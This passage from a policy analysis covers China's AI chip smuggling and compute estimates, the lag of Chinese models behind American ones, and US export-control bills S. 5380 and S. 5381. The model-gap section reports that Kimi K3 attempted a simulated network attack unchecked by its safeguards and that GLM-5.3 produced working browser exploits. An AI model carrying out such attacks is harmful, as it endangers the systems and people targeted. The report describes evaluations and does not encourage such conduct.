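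Epoch AI's median estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch assumed that smugglers moved better chips. Epoch estimated 23 percent more chips than ChinaTalk but 47 percent more computing power, because it thought that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's powerful Blackwell generation.

The two estimates are less independent than they seem. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for sellers and volumes. Both estimates also relied heavily on one federal indictment concerning $2.5 billion of servers. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after that case became public.

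Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At the price per H100-equivalent that Epoch AI used for the servers in the indictment, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a third port. Some of these servers may also be counted already in the known smuggling cases.

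Researchers can also identify buyers from public records. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the investigative non-profit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace restricted Nvidia chips. Kondi found purchases by Chinese universities and shipments through Southeast Asia, and identified the owners of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips.

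### China's total computing power

ChinaTalk counted chips from every source it could identify and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

| Source | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from foreign companies | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 193,500 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
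| Total | 1.8 million | 2.8 million | 4.8 million |

The totals come from ChinaTalk's overall range, so the low and high columns do not add up exactly. The figures for lawful purchases are the most reliable, because analysts can work out much of Nvidia's and AMD's Chinese business from their public filings. The figures for remote use are the least certain. A separate analysis in May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put it anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents.

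A second ChinaTalk author, Nick Corvino, instead estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, and also got roughly 2.8 million. The two writers compared results only after finishing, so the agreement is encouraging, but both thought their estimates were reliable only to within a factor of ten.

A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) An H100 performs about one petaflop on 16-bit numbers and two on 8-bit numbers, so the official figure equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials used 16-bit numbers and about 800,000 if they used 8-bit ones. ChinaTalk's central estimate for chips inside China is 1.8 million.

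Estimates of China's share of the world's computing power range from 5 to 15 percent, largely because they measure different things:

- Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. This leaves out smuggled chips.
- About 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to China and 72 percent to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. China's share includes the chips it makes itself.
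- ChinaTalk's total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading designers have sold, but more than a third of it consists of chips outside China.
- China had 15 percent and the United States 75 percent of the performance in a database of known AI supercomputers, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A secret data centre would not appear in it.

These numbers can also go out of date quickly. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a November 2026 Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so letting them in would increase the computing power inside China by roughly a third.

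### The share that comes from diverted chips

Public estimates are enough for a rough calculation of the percentage the bill calls for. The simplest method is to divide an estimate of diversion by an estimate of the total, but this can give impossible results. For example, Epoch AI's high estimate of diversion, 1.6 million H100-equivalents, is 89 percent of ChinaTalk's low estimate of the total, 1.8 million. That would leave only 200,000 for everything else, about half the lowest estimate of lawful purchases.

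It is better to calculate a new total for each case:

share = diverted chips ÷ (diverted chips + lawful purchases + Chinese-made chips)

The table uses Epoch AI's figures for diversion and ChinaTalk's for the other sources. The low case combines the low estimate of diversion with high estimates of everything else, and the high case does the reverse.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
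| All chips inside China | 1,960,000 | 2,024,000 | 2,555,000 |
| Diverted share | 15% | 33% | 63% |
| Total including remote use | 3,760,000 | 3,050,000 | 3,155,000 |
| Diverted share | 8% | 22% | 51% |

Diverted chips could thus provide between a twelfth and nearly two thirds of the total. The true figure is unlikely to be at either end, because several estimates would all have to be wrong in ways that push the share in the same direction. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 alone, a similarly wide range.

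The central estimate also depends on what the total includes. Leaving out remote use raises the estimate from 22 to 33 percent on the same evidence about smuggling. The bill treats Chinese use of foreign computing power as a separate subject, which suggests that officials should leave it out here. If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong, the estimate would fall from 33 to 25 percent, even though the number of smuggled chips would be the same.

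### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so analysts often use the gap between open-weight and closed models to measure China's lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on an index that combines many tests. It measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

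On Epoch AI's own index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Barry puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

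In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the US Commerce Department centre that tests Chinese models, reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of about two months.

CAISI ran nine tests in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then used a statistical method from school examinations, in which a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on the resulting scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, a model with GPT-5.5's score would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

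The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek. On one public mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent. On a private programming test built by CAISI, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Public tests can hide such a gap because developers can train models on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and any test that is too easy will fail to separate two good models. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models trailing by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones.

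How far behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 appears depends on what is tested. By Raschka's measure, it was 95 days behind when its weights came out. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested its hacking skills and found it far behind the leaders. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 also failed to gain full control of a target in any of 41 tasks, while the best models succeeded about 20 times. The institutes called these results preliminary and used only a small set of tests.

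A model that is well behind can still be dangerous. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a later experiment by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Officials assessing dangerous abilities under the bill would need to say what a model can do as well as how many months behind it is.

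All these estimates leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier in private. Chinese developers also keep some models closed, so the best open-weight model may not be the best Chinese one.

### Who in government already measures this

CAISI has tested successive Chinese models since 2025. It called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025, and DeepSeek V4 took that position in spring 2026. In the fiscal 2026 spending law, Congress gave NIST $10 million to evaluate the abilities and vulnerabilities of China's leading models and to estimate the gap between Chinese and American progress, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities*. S. 5382 would therefore add less on models than on other subjects. Its main additions on models would be virology and the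 ability to automate AI research, which were not among CAISI's five fields.

In spring 2026 the House Appropriations Committee proposed another report in its draft spending bill for fiscal 2027. The State Department would have 180 days to identify China's leading AI companies, compare Chinese and American approaches to AI safety, and measure progress towards AI that can do research and improve itself without human help. It would have to measure that progress with "independent, publicly available benchmarks". Outsiders could then check the results, but CAISI's experience suggests that public tests make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. The draft would also fund work on ways to verify possible international agreements on AI.

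Official figures on hardware are scarcer. BIS has its licensing records, and Kessler has told Congress about Huawei's output and H200 deliveries. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries' AI computing power in February, and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds. They left China out of a chart of planned expansion because they had too little information. ChinaTalk hoped that the government had a credible secret estimate of China's total computing power, but did not know of one.

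### What intelligence and legal powers could add

Legal powers could narrow the estimate of remote use the most. American cloud companies know who pays them, but the four largest all declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms. The government could make them report it through a "know your customer" rule, which the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. The licence requirement that BIS introduced in November 2026 should also lead to applications that name the larger Chinese customers. The bill would not give officials new power to demand records, so the Commerce Department would have to rely on rules like these.

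Inspections could improve the estimate of diversion. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to figures cited by Epoch AI. American officials could make more such comparisons if foreign governments let them in. They could not inspect companies they didn't know about, so they would still have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Intelligence agencies could also estimate diversion by finding out which chips are running in large Chinese data centres, then subtracting lawful purchases and Chinese-made chips.

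The United States has little legal power over SMIC, Huawei and CXMT, which hold the best data on yields and memory stocks. An informant or an intercepted message might supply those figures and also reveal how an unreleased Chinese model performs.

Even perfect access to present-day facts would leave some uncertainty. Chinese models trail by different amounts in mathematics and hacking, so any single figure for the gap depends on how the two are combined. Forecasts of Huawei's output in 2028 depend on how quickly CXMT expands its production of high-bandwidth memory, which CXMT itself cannot yet know.

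## A ten-year limit for prosecuting export violations

If three quarters of the computing power smuggled into China has gone undetected, as Epoch AI's central estimate assumes, the deadline for prosecuting many violations may pass before anyone discovers them. S. 5380 would extend that deadline from five years to ten.

### The present limits and the new one

ECRA has no time limit of its own, so two general statutes apply. Section 2462 of title 28 of the US Code gives the government five years to start a case for a civil penalty. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court held that this period begins when the violation occurs, even if the government discovers it later. Section 3282 of title 18 gives prosecutors five years from a crime to obtain a grand jury indictment or file an information, which is a charge that needs no grand jury.

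S. 5380 would add longer time limits to section 1760 of ECRA, which defines export violations and their penalties. BIS would have ten years from "the date of the violation" to start a civil case, which it could do by issuing a charging letter. Prosecutors would have ten years from "the latest date of the violation". The bill would not make any new conduct illegal or change the maximum penalties.

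The clause on charging letters addresses an old uncertainty about which step the government must take before the deadline. In *United States v. Core Laboratories* (1985), a federal appeals court stopped the government from collecting an export penalty that the Commerce Department had already imposed, because the government had sued more than five years after the violation. Another appeals court took the opposite view two years later, in *United States v. Meyer*. Under S. 5380, BIS could use the date of its charging letter to show that it had acted in time. The clause probably does not cover a *proposed* charging letter, the draft that BIS often sends a company privately to open settlement talks.

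The bill could help foreign violators in one respect. The five-year civil limit protects an offender only if the government could find the person or the property in the United States during that time. In *SEC v. Straub* (2013), a federal judge in New York let a case go ahead against foreign executives because they had stayed outside the country. S. 5380 has no such condition. A trader in Hong Kong who never visits the United States may have no time limit to rely on now, but under the bill could claim one after ten years. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and Congress could prevent it by copying the condition into the new text.

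The new limits would apply only to violations under section 1760. ECRA's anti-boycott rules, which restrict American companies' participation in certain foreign boycotts, have penalties in a separate section of the U.S. Code, so they would apparently keep the five-year limit.

### The 2024 change for sanctions

Congress has already made the same change for sanctions, which bar dealings with named people, companies and governments. On 24 April 2024 President Biden signed a law that gave the government ten years to bring civil and criminal cases under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Trading with the Enemy Act. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *New and Extended Statute of Limitations for Many Sanctions Violations*, describes these as two of the most commonly used sanctions laws.

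As a result, one shipment can now have two deadlines. Suppose a company sent a server to Iran without permission in June 2023. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces sanctions, could bring a civil case until June 2033, but BIS would have only until June 2028. If the company had sent the server to an unsanctioned buyer in Shenzhen, OFAC would have no case and only the BIS deadline would apply. It is hard to see why the government should have half as long to pursue a chip smuggler as a sanctions violator, and this mismatch is a better argument for S. 5380 than most of those its sponsors have offered.

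The 2024 law had no separate instructions for old violations, so OFAC's *Guidance on Extension of Statute of Limitations* (2024) explained how the longer limit applied to them. It covered any violation whose original time limit had not expired when the president signed the law, which meant violations after 24 April 2019. The guidance covered only civil cases. Baker McKenzie's *OFAC Issues Guidance on the Extension of Statute of Limitations* predicted that the Justice Department would treat crimes the same way, to avoid breaching the Constitution.

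The two texts differ by one word. In the 2024 law, the civil limit runs from the "latest date of the violation". S. 5380 uses "latest" for crimes but omits it for civil cases. This could matter when a violation continues over time, such as when a company keeps servicing a machine that it exported unlawfully. BIS would want to count from the last service visit, and the company's lawyers would argue that the missing word means the limit starts earlier.

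### Which old violations would gain time

S. 5380 has no clause on past violations and no effective date, so it would take effect when the president signed it. BIS would most likely follow OFAC's approach. If the president signed on 1 March 2027, the dividing line would be 1 March 2022:

| Date of unlawful shipment | Five-year limit ends | Status on 1 March 2027 | Limit under S. 5380 |
|---|---|---|---|
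| 15 June 2021 | 15 June 2026 | Expired | Stays expired |
| 15 June 2022 | 15 June 2027 | Three and a half months left | 15 June 2032 |
| 15 June 2023 | 15 June 2028 | Fifteen and a half months left | 15 June 2033 |
| 15 June 2027 | Not applicable | Has not happened | 15 June 2037 |

Congress could not reopen the 2021 shipment to criminal prosecution. In *Stogner v. California* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that reviving an expired prosecution violates the Constitution's ban on *ex post facto* laws, which punish people retroactively. California had passed a law that allowed prosecutions for sexual abuse of children after the time limit had run out, and in 1998 a grand jury indicted Marion Stogner for acts between 1955 and 1973, when the limit was three years. The court added that its ruling did not affect extensions of limits that had not yet expired, so prosecutors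 could use the extra time for the 2022 and 2023 shipments.

Congress has more freedom with civil penalties, because the *ex post facto* ban generally covers only criminal punishment. But courts presume that Congress does not mean to reopen expired claims unless it says so clearly, and S. 5380 has no such language.

If a smuggler sent both the 2021 and 2023 shipments as part of one conspiracy, the time limit for charging the conspiracy would normally run from its end. Prosecutors could still charge the whole scheme and show the jury evidence of the 2021 shipment.

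### Records and related charges

BIS requires exporters to keep records of a transaction for five years, usually counted from the export or from any later re-export they know about. S. 5380 would not change this rule. A company could therefore lawfully delete its files on a June 2023 shipment in June 2028, then receive a charging letter about it in 2033.

BIS could extend its record-keeping rule by regulation, as OFAC did. OFAC published its ten-year rule in September 2024, and the rule took effect on 12 March 2025, ten and a half months after the president signed the longer time limit. If BIS took as long after a signature on 1 March 2027, its rule would take effect in mid-January 2028. By then, exporters could have deleted their files on shipments made between March 2022 and mid-January 2023, although the government could still bring cases over them. Those ten months include the first three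 months of the AI chip controls. BIS could avoid most of this gap by publishing its rule soon after enactment.

OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) describes three relevant comments that OFAC received on its rule. One asked for more time to buy storage and change procedures. OFAC answered that companies had known about the new time limit since April 2024 and that the six-month delay before the rule took effect was enough. Another warned that European money-laundering rules oblige banks to delete some customer records after five years. OFAC accepted that the rules might conflict and said it already took such conflicts into account when judging violations. It changed nothing in response. A BIS rule would cover fewer banks, but exporters with European offices could face similar conflicts over personal data.

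In chip cases, prosecutors often add charges of smuggling, false statements to the government, or general conspiracy to the export charge. Those added charges would keep the five-year limit, so in the sixth year after a shipment prosecutors could bring only the export charge, unless another crime had a longer limit.

That would do little to reduce the possible sentence, because the export charge carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with ten for smuggling and usually five for a false statement. But it could weaken prosecutors' position in plea negotiations, where they often drop some charges in return for a guilty plea. Lying to BIS to obtain a licence is itself a violation of section 1760, so prosecutors could still charge that lie for up to ten years afterwards.

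### Extra time under existing law

The government already has several ways to get more than five years to bring a case. The simplest is a tolling agreement, in which a company under investigation agrees to pause the limitation period for a set time. Companies sign because they may otherwise be charged immediately, and because BIS counts cooperation in their favour when it sets a fine. A smuggler who does not know about the investigation, or who has shut down the front company, will not sign one.

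If prosecutors need evidence from abroad, section 3292 of title 18 lets them ask a judge to suspend the time limit while they wait for a foreign government to answer an official request. This is useful in chip smuggling cases, where bank records and shipping papers are often in Singapore or Malaysia. The suspension can last up to three years, so a criminal case can start as late as eight years after the crime. If S. 5380 became law, that could rise to 13 years. BIS cannot use section 3292 in its own civil cases.

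The five-year deadline also applies only to the indictment, so the arrest can come later. Prosecutors can indict a suspect who lives in China, keep the indictment secret, and wait for the suspect to travel to a country that will make an arrest. Before the deadline, they need enough evidence to persuade a grand jury. The cases most likely to miss it are those in which investigators discover the shipment very late or cannot identify who was responsible for it.

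### Whether five years is too short

Husted and Warner's claim that Chinese smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute is impossible to test on AI chips yet. No violation of the October 2022 chip controls will be five years old until October 2027. Other cases involving China show how long an investigation can take:

| Case | Conduct | Known start of inquiry | Charge or settlement | Time since first violation | Time since last violation |
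|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics sent through China to Iran | May 2007 to July 2020 | Not announced | January 2024 | 16 years 8 months | 3 years 6 months |
| Cadence: chip design software for a Chinese military university | February 2015 to April 2021 | February 2021 | July 2025 | 10 years 5 months | 4 years 3 months |
| Applied Materials: chipmaking machines for SMIC | 2021 to 2022 | 2022 | February 2026 | About 5 years | 3 to 4 years |
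| ALX Solutions: Nvidia chips for China | October 2022 to July 2025 | Not announced | August 2025 | 2 years 10 months | About 1 month |
| Super Micro servers for China | 2024 to 2025 | Not announced | March 2026 | About 2 years | About 1 year |

In all five cases the government acted within five years of the last violation it identified. None of them needed the longer limit.

The two AI cases moved quickly. In one, prosecutors accuse two people of using ALX Solutions, a small California company, to ship Nvidia chips to China through other countries. The other is the $2.5 billion server indictment, which names three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both based part of their smuggling estimates on that indictment. But the speed of cases that reached court is weak evidence about the rest, because investigators have yet to find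 the smugglers who hide their tracks well.

The Iranian case gives the senators more support. Prosecutors allege that four Chinese nationals used front companies to send American electronics to Iran for 13 years. Prosecutors could bring charges because the alleged scheme continued until 2020. If it had stopped in 2018, the ordinary five-year limit would have run out in 2023, before a grand jury indicted the four.

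The two corporate cases were slow instead because the government spent years investigating and negotiating after it learned of the problem. BIS sent Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, a subpoena in February 2021, and the company agreed to plead guilty more than four years later. By then most of its unlawful sales were over five years old, but prosecutors charged a single conspiracy that had lasted until April 2021. Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of chipmaking equipment, received a subpoena in 2022 and agreed in 2026 to pay about $252 million. More investigators might have shortened these delays, which could have helped as much as a later deadline.

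No chip or chipmaking case is publicly known to have lapsed, but this is weak evidence that none has, because agencies rarely announce the cases they give up. In *Core Laboratories*, the government lost an export penalty to the five-year limit because it sued too late to collect the money, although investigators had found the violation in time. BIS could settle much of the argument by telling Congress how many investigations it has closed because time ran out, but S. 5380 does not require it to.

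The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3203, Stop Chinese Fentanyl Act of 2023* (2023), gives a rough idea of how many late cases to expect. It covers an earlier bill that made the same change for sanctions, and it put the extra fines at $77 million in total through 2033, starting at $2 million in 2026 and rising to $14 million a year by 2032. The office, which used information from OFAC, did not expect a large number of old cases, but it warned that the figure was very uncertain. Export fines could follow a different pattern, since the Applied Materials settlement alone was more than three times the whole estimate.

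### The objections

The sponsors' argument is about smugglers, but the bill would also double the time BIS has to seek fines for honest mistakes. A manufacturer that misreads the control list in 2027 could receive a charging letter in 2037, after the engineer who classified the product has retired. It would have to establish which version of the rules applied at the time of the export, which is hard for chips because BIS has rewritten the limits several times since 2022.

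Supporters can reply that old evidence hurts the government too, because it has to prove the violation. Emails, invoices and customs filings also last longer than memories, and BIS usually handles minor errors with a warning letter. These points are reasonable, but they do not explain why careless companies should face the longer limit. Congress could have applied the ten-year limit only to violations that were wilful or that someone took steps to hide, and kept five years for the rest. It made no such distinction for sanctions in 2024.

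Keeping records for longer would cost some companies more than others. Businesses with transactions subject to OFAC's rules already have to keep those records for ten years, and many will find it simpler to keep all their records that long. An exporter that sells only to ordinary customers in China or Taiwan would face a new expense if BIS extended its own record-keeping rule. Storing the files is cheap, but keeping them readable and searchable through a decade of software changes and staff turnover costs more.

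Buyers of companies can also inherit liability for violations that happened before the purchase. BIS established this in 2002 in a case against Sigma-Aldrich, a chemicals company that had bought a business with unlicensed exports. A buyer today generally checks the past five years of exports. Under S. 5380 the period would lengthen gradually, because the bill would not allow prosecution of violations whose time limit had already expired. In the example above, a buyer on 1 March 2027 would still need to look back only to March 2022. A year later it would have to check six years, and it would not have to check the full ten until March 2032.

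Buyers can partly protect themselves by holding back some of the price or making the seller promise to cover later fines, although a promise is worth little if the seller has dissolved by the time BIS acts. Since 2023 the Justice Department has also had a policy of generally not prosecuting a buyer that reports the seller's crimes within six months of the purchase, cooperates and fixes the problem. That policy does not bind BIS, which would decide separately whether to seek a civil fine.

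A longer limit could also make the agencies slower. Officials with too many cases tend to work on those with the nearest deadlines, so an investigation they must now finish by 2028 could wait until 2033. By then the chips would be obsolete and the smuggler might have sent many more. Penalties that late can still deter others, but they would come too late to keep that smuggler's chips out of China. The bill would do the most good if BIS used the extra years for cases it discovers late and kept its current pace on the others.

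### H.R. 8202

Ryan Mackenzie and Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House companion bill, H.R. 8202, on 6 April 2026. Its operative text is identical to that of S. 5380, so the chambers would have no differences to negotiate if each passed its own version unchanged.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8202 by 44 votes to 0 on 22 April, without amendment. The committee considered 22 bills that day, most of them on export controls, and its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) shows that eight passed by the same vote. Members were more divided over who should control the rules, and a bill to let the Departments of State, Defense and Energy propose export regulations passed by only 25 to 19. Nobody voted against H.R. 8202 probably because extending a deadline gives no department new authority over licensing and doesn't stop any company from making a sale.

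The committee also voted unanimously for H.R. 5853, which would increase civil fines. According to FDD Action, which endorsed both this bill and the ten-year limit bill, H.R. 5853 would double the maximum fine based on a transaction's value and raise the flat maximum to $1.2 million per violation. If both bills became law, an unlicensed sale of $30 million in servers could lead to a fine of $120 million, and BIS would have ten years to seek it. Another bill the committee approved would reward whistleblowers, whose information could reveal old violations.

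In June Mackenzie proposed the same text as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. If Congress passes neither the standalone bill nor the amendment by 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again, with about nine months left before the first violations of the October 2022 chip rule become too old to prosecute. After that, each month of delay would prevent prosecution over another month of early chip shipments.

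## The ADVERSARIES Act: American subsidiaries of blacklisted companies

S. 5381 would require BIS to determine whether, and on what scale, American subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List or the Military End User List lawfully buy what their parents cannot. A longer time limit would not help against any such sales, because they are legal.

### How the gap works

The gap comes from definitions in ECRA, which allows BIS to keep a list of "foreign persons" who threaten national security and to restrict exports, re-exports and in-country transfers to them. A company is a foreign person if it is neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there. BIS therefore cannot put an American subsidiary on the Entity List, according to *Support the ADVERSARIES Act*, a summary from the office of Rep. Max Miller, the Ohio Republican who sponsors the House bill.

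The other definition, of an in-country transfer, covers only transfers within a *foreign* country, so BIS generally has no power to require a licence when a distributor in Dallas sells servers to a subsidiary in Houston.

Export controls still limit what the subsidiary can do with the servers. Sending them to its parent would be an export to a listed company, as would emailing the parent controlled design files.

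| What the Houston subsidiary does | Does its parent's listing create a licence requirement? |
|---|---|
| Buys servers from a distributor in Dallas | No |
| Uses the servers in its own Texas data centre | No |
| Ships the servers to its parent in China | Yes |
| Sends its parent controlled technology | Yes |
| Exports servers to an unlisted company in Malaysia | Only if the parent takes part, for example as the purchaser |

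Other rules can apply even where the listing does not. If the subsidiary shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese engineer in Houston, the law treats this as an export to China. Letting the engineer use a server usually doesn't count as an export, because using a chip doesn't reveal how to make it. Sellers are also barred from selling to a buyer they know is planning an unlawful export. Knowing includes being aware that such a plan is highly probable, so the Dallas distributor can't ignore obvious warning signs.

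A subsidiary that obeys all these rules can still benefit its parent. It can rent out its computing power or sell servers to unlisted companies abroad, and its profits belong to its owners.

### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, many foreign subsidiaries of listed companies could also buy what their parents could not. In *Annex 1 US Significantly Expands Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb gives the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. The listing did not cover the office unless BIS had listed the office too or there was information that the goods were intended for the Chinese company.

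BIS changed this on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, often called the 50 percent rule. It extended the restrictions of both lists to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. Their holdings are added together, so the rule covers a company if one listed firm owns 30 percent and another owns 25 percent. Cleary Gottlieb's *US Significantly Expands Export Control Restricted Party Lists to Reach Affiliates* explains that sellers became responsible for finding out who owned their foreign customers. They are liable for an unlicensed sale even if they did not know about the listed owner.

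There is more than one way to calculate indirect ownership. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a server maker, multiplying the two shares gives the listed company only 25 percent of the server maker. BIS followed the Treasury's method for sanctions, which treats the holding company itself as restricted and counts its whole 50 percent, so the BIS rule covers the server maker. S. 5381 uses the same threshold and includes indirect ownership, but does not specify how to calculate it.

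The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers need. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. Four days earlier, BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extended it until 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason for the extension, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links it to the truce. BIS also postponed considering public comments on the rule.

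Unless BIS acts again, the Affiliates Rule will return a week after the current Congress ends. It covers only foreign affiliates, so it will not apply to American subsidiaries. A listed company's Malaysian subsidiary would then need a licence for goods that its Texas subsidiary could still buy without one, which would give the company a reason to shift purchasing to the United States.

### How the House bill became a study

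Three weeks after the suspension began, Miller and three other Republicans introduced H.R. 6331, which would have changed both of the ECRA definitions behind the gap. It would have extended the term "foreign person" to cover:

- every company on the Entity List or the Military End User List;
- every company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies;
- every subsidiary or affiliate in which such a company holds at least 50 percent, "wherever located".

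The bill would also have deleted the word "foreign" from the definition of an in-country transfer, which would have let BIS control sales inside the United States. Without this change, BIS could have put the Houston subsidiary on the Entity List but could not have required a licence for its purchase in Dallas.

BIS would have had to list the subsidiaries and rewrite its regulations before these changes could ban any sale. Miller presented the bill as common sense in *Congressman Max Miller Introduces ADVERSARIES Act to Close Export-Control Loophole*, arguing that if an adversary owns or controls a company, "it shouldn't matter what address is on its letterhead".

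By the following spring, the bill had changed to require a study. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), published the day before the House Foreign Affairs Committee met on 22 April, describes it as requiring BIS to study the "foreign person" loophole and the risks of technology that foreign adversaries control inside the United States. The committee replaced the original text with a substitute from Miller and approved it 44 to 0. By the end of July, LegiScan had recorded no further action and listed only the original text.

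The best public guide to the substitute is probably the amendment that Miller offered to the House's annual defence bill in June, which matches FDD Action's description. S. 5381 is nearly identical to that amendment, and both misname the Senate committee that would receive the report as "Banking, House, and Urban Affairs". The main difference is that the report under S. 5381 would cover the extent to which American affiliates are acquiring restricted items, while the report under Miller's amendment would cover only whether they can and how this affects the controls. The Senate version is better, because the harm from the loophole depends on how much companies use it.

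Neither the committee's summary nor FDD Action's alert explains why the bill shrank, but the truce is one likely reason. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, wanted to write the Affiliates Rule into law when BIS issued it, according to Inside Trade's *Foreign Affairs chair* (2025). After the rule's suspension, a law with the same 50 percent threshold would have conflicted with the administration's agreement with Beijing.

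The original bill was also very broad. Read literally, it would have let BIS regulate sales between any two American companies, including those with no Chinese owner, because it deleted the word "foreign". The Pentagon's list would have extended the bill to businesses outside the chip trade. The Chinese internet company Tencent has been on that list since January 2025, so its Los Angeles video game company, Riot Games, would have become a foreign person under export control law.

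### The six questions

S. 5381 drops the Pentagon's list and asks only about the two lists that BIS keeps. Its review must address six questions:

- whether American affiliates can acquire items that export controls keep from their ultimate parent companies;
- if they can, to what extent they do so, and how this affects the controls;
- what risks to national security or export controls come from information and communications technology and services that foreign adversaries control;
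- whether any particular sectors of that technology pose undue risk;
- what steps BIS and its technology office intend to take within the next year;
- what changes to American law would help.

If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, BIS would have to finish the review by 1 April and report to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees by 1 May. The bill provides no money for the work.

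BIS would have to act through its Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, an unusual choice for a review of export controls. The office mainly examines technology that foreign companies supply to Americans, such as software, network equipment and connected cars. In June 2024 it barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, including through its American subsidiary.

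The office can therefore use its powers on a company incorporated in the United States, but they are designed for what such a company sells. They would be better suited to a Chinese-owned firm's sale of servers to an American hospital than to Nvidia's sale of chips to that firm. The office's experience investigating foreign ownership would still be useful.

Whether affiliates can acquire restricted items looks like an easy legal question, since Miller's office has already answered it. Officials would mostly need to confirm where other rules apply. But the bill's wording could cause trouble, because it refers to items that an affiliate's "ultimate parent" cannot obtain, and the ultimate parent of a state-owned Chinese company may be a government body on neither list. For the review to make sense, officials would have to read "ultimate parent" to mean the listed company.

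Measuring actual purchases would be much harder. Exporters file records when goods leave the country, but a sale between two American companies creates no such record. The government also has no register of who owns American companies. A 2021 law would have required most of them to report their owners to the Treasury, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025.

Officials could make progress in 90 days if they began with advanced AI chips. Nvidia knows its main partners, so BIS could ask the company for their names and order volumes, then investigate who owns them. A report that tried to count every purchase of every controlled item would probably be much weaker.

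### Aivres and Inspur

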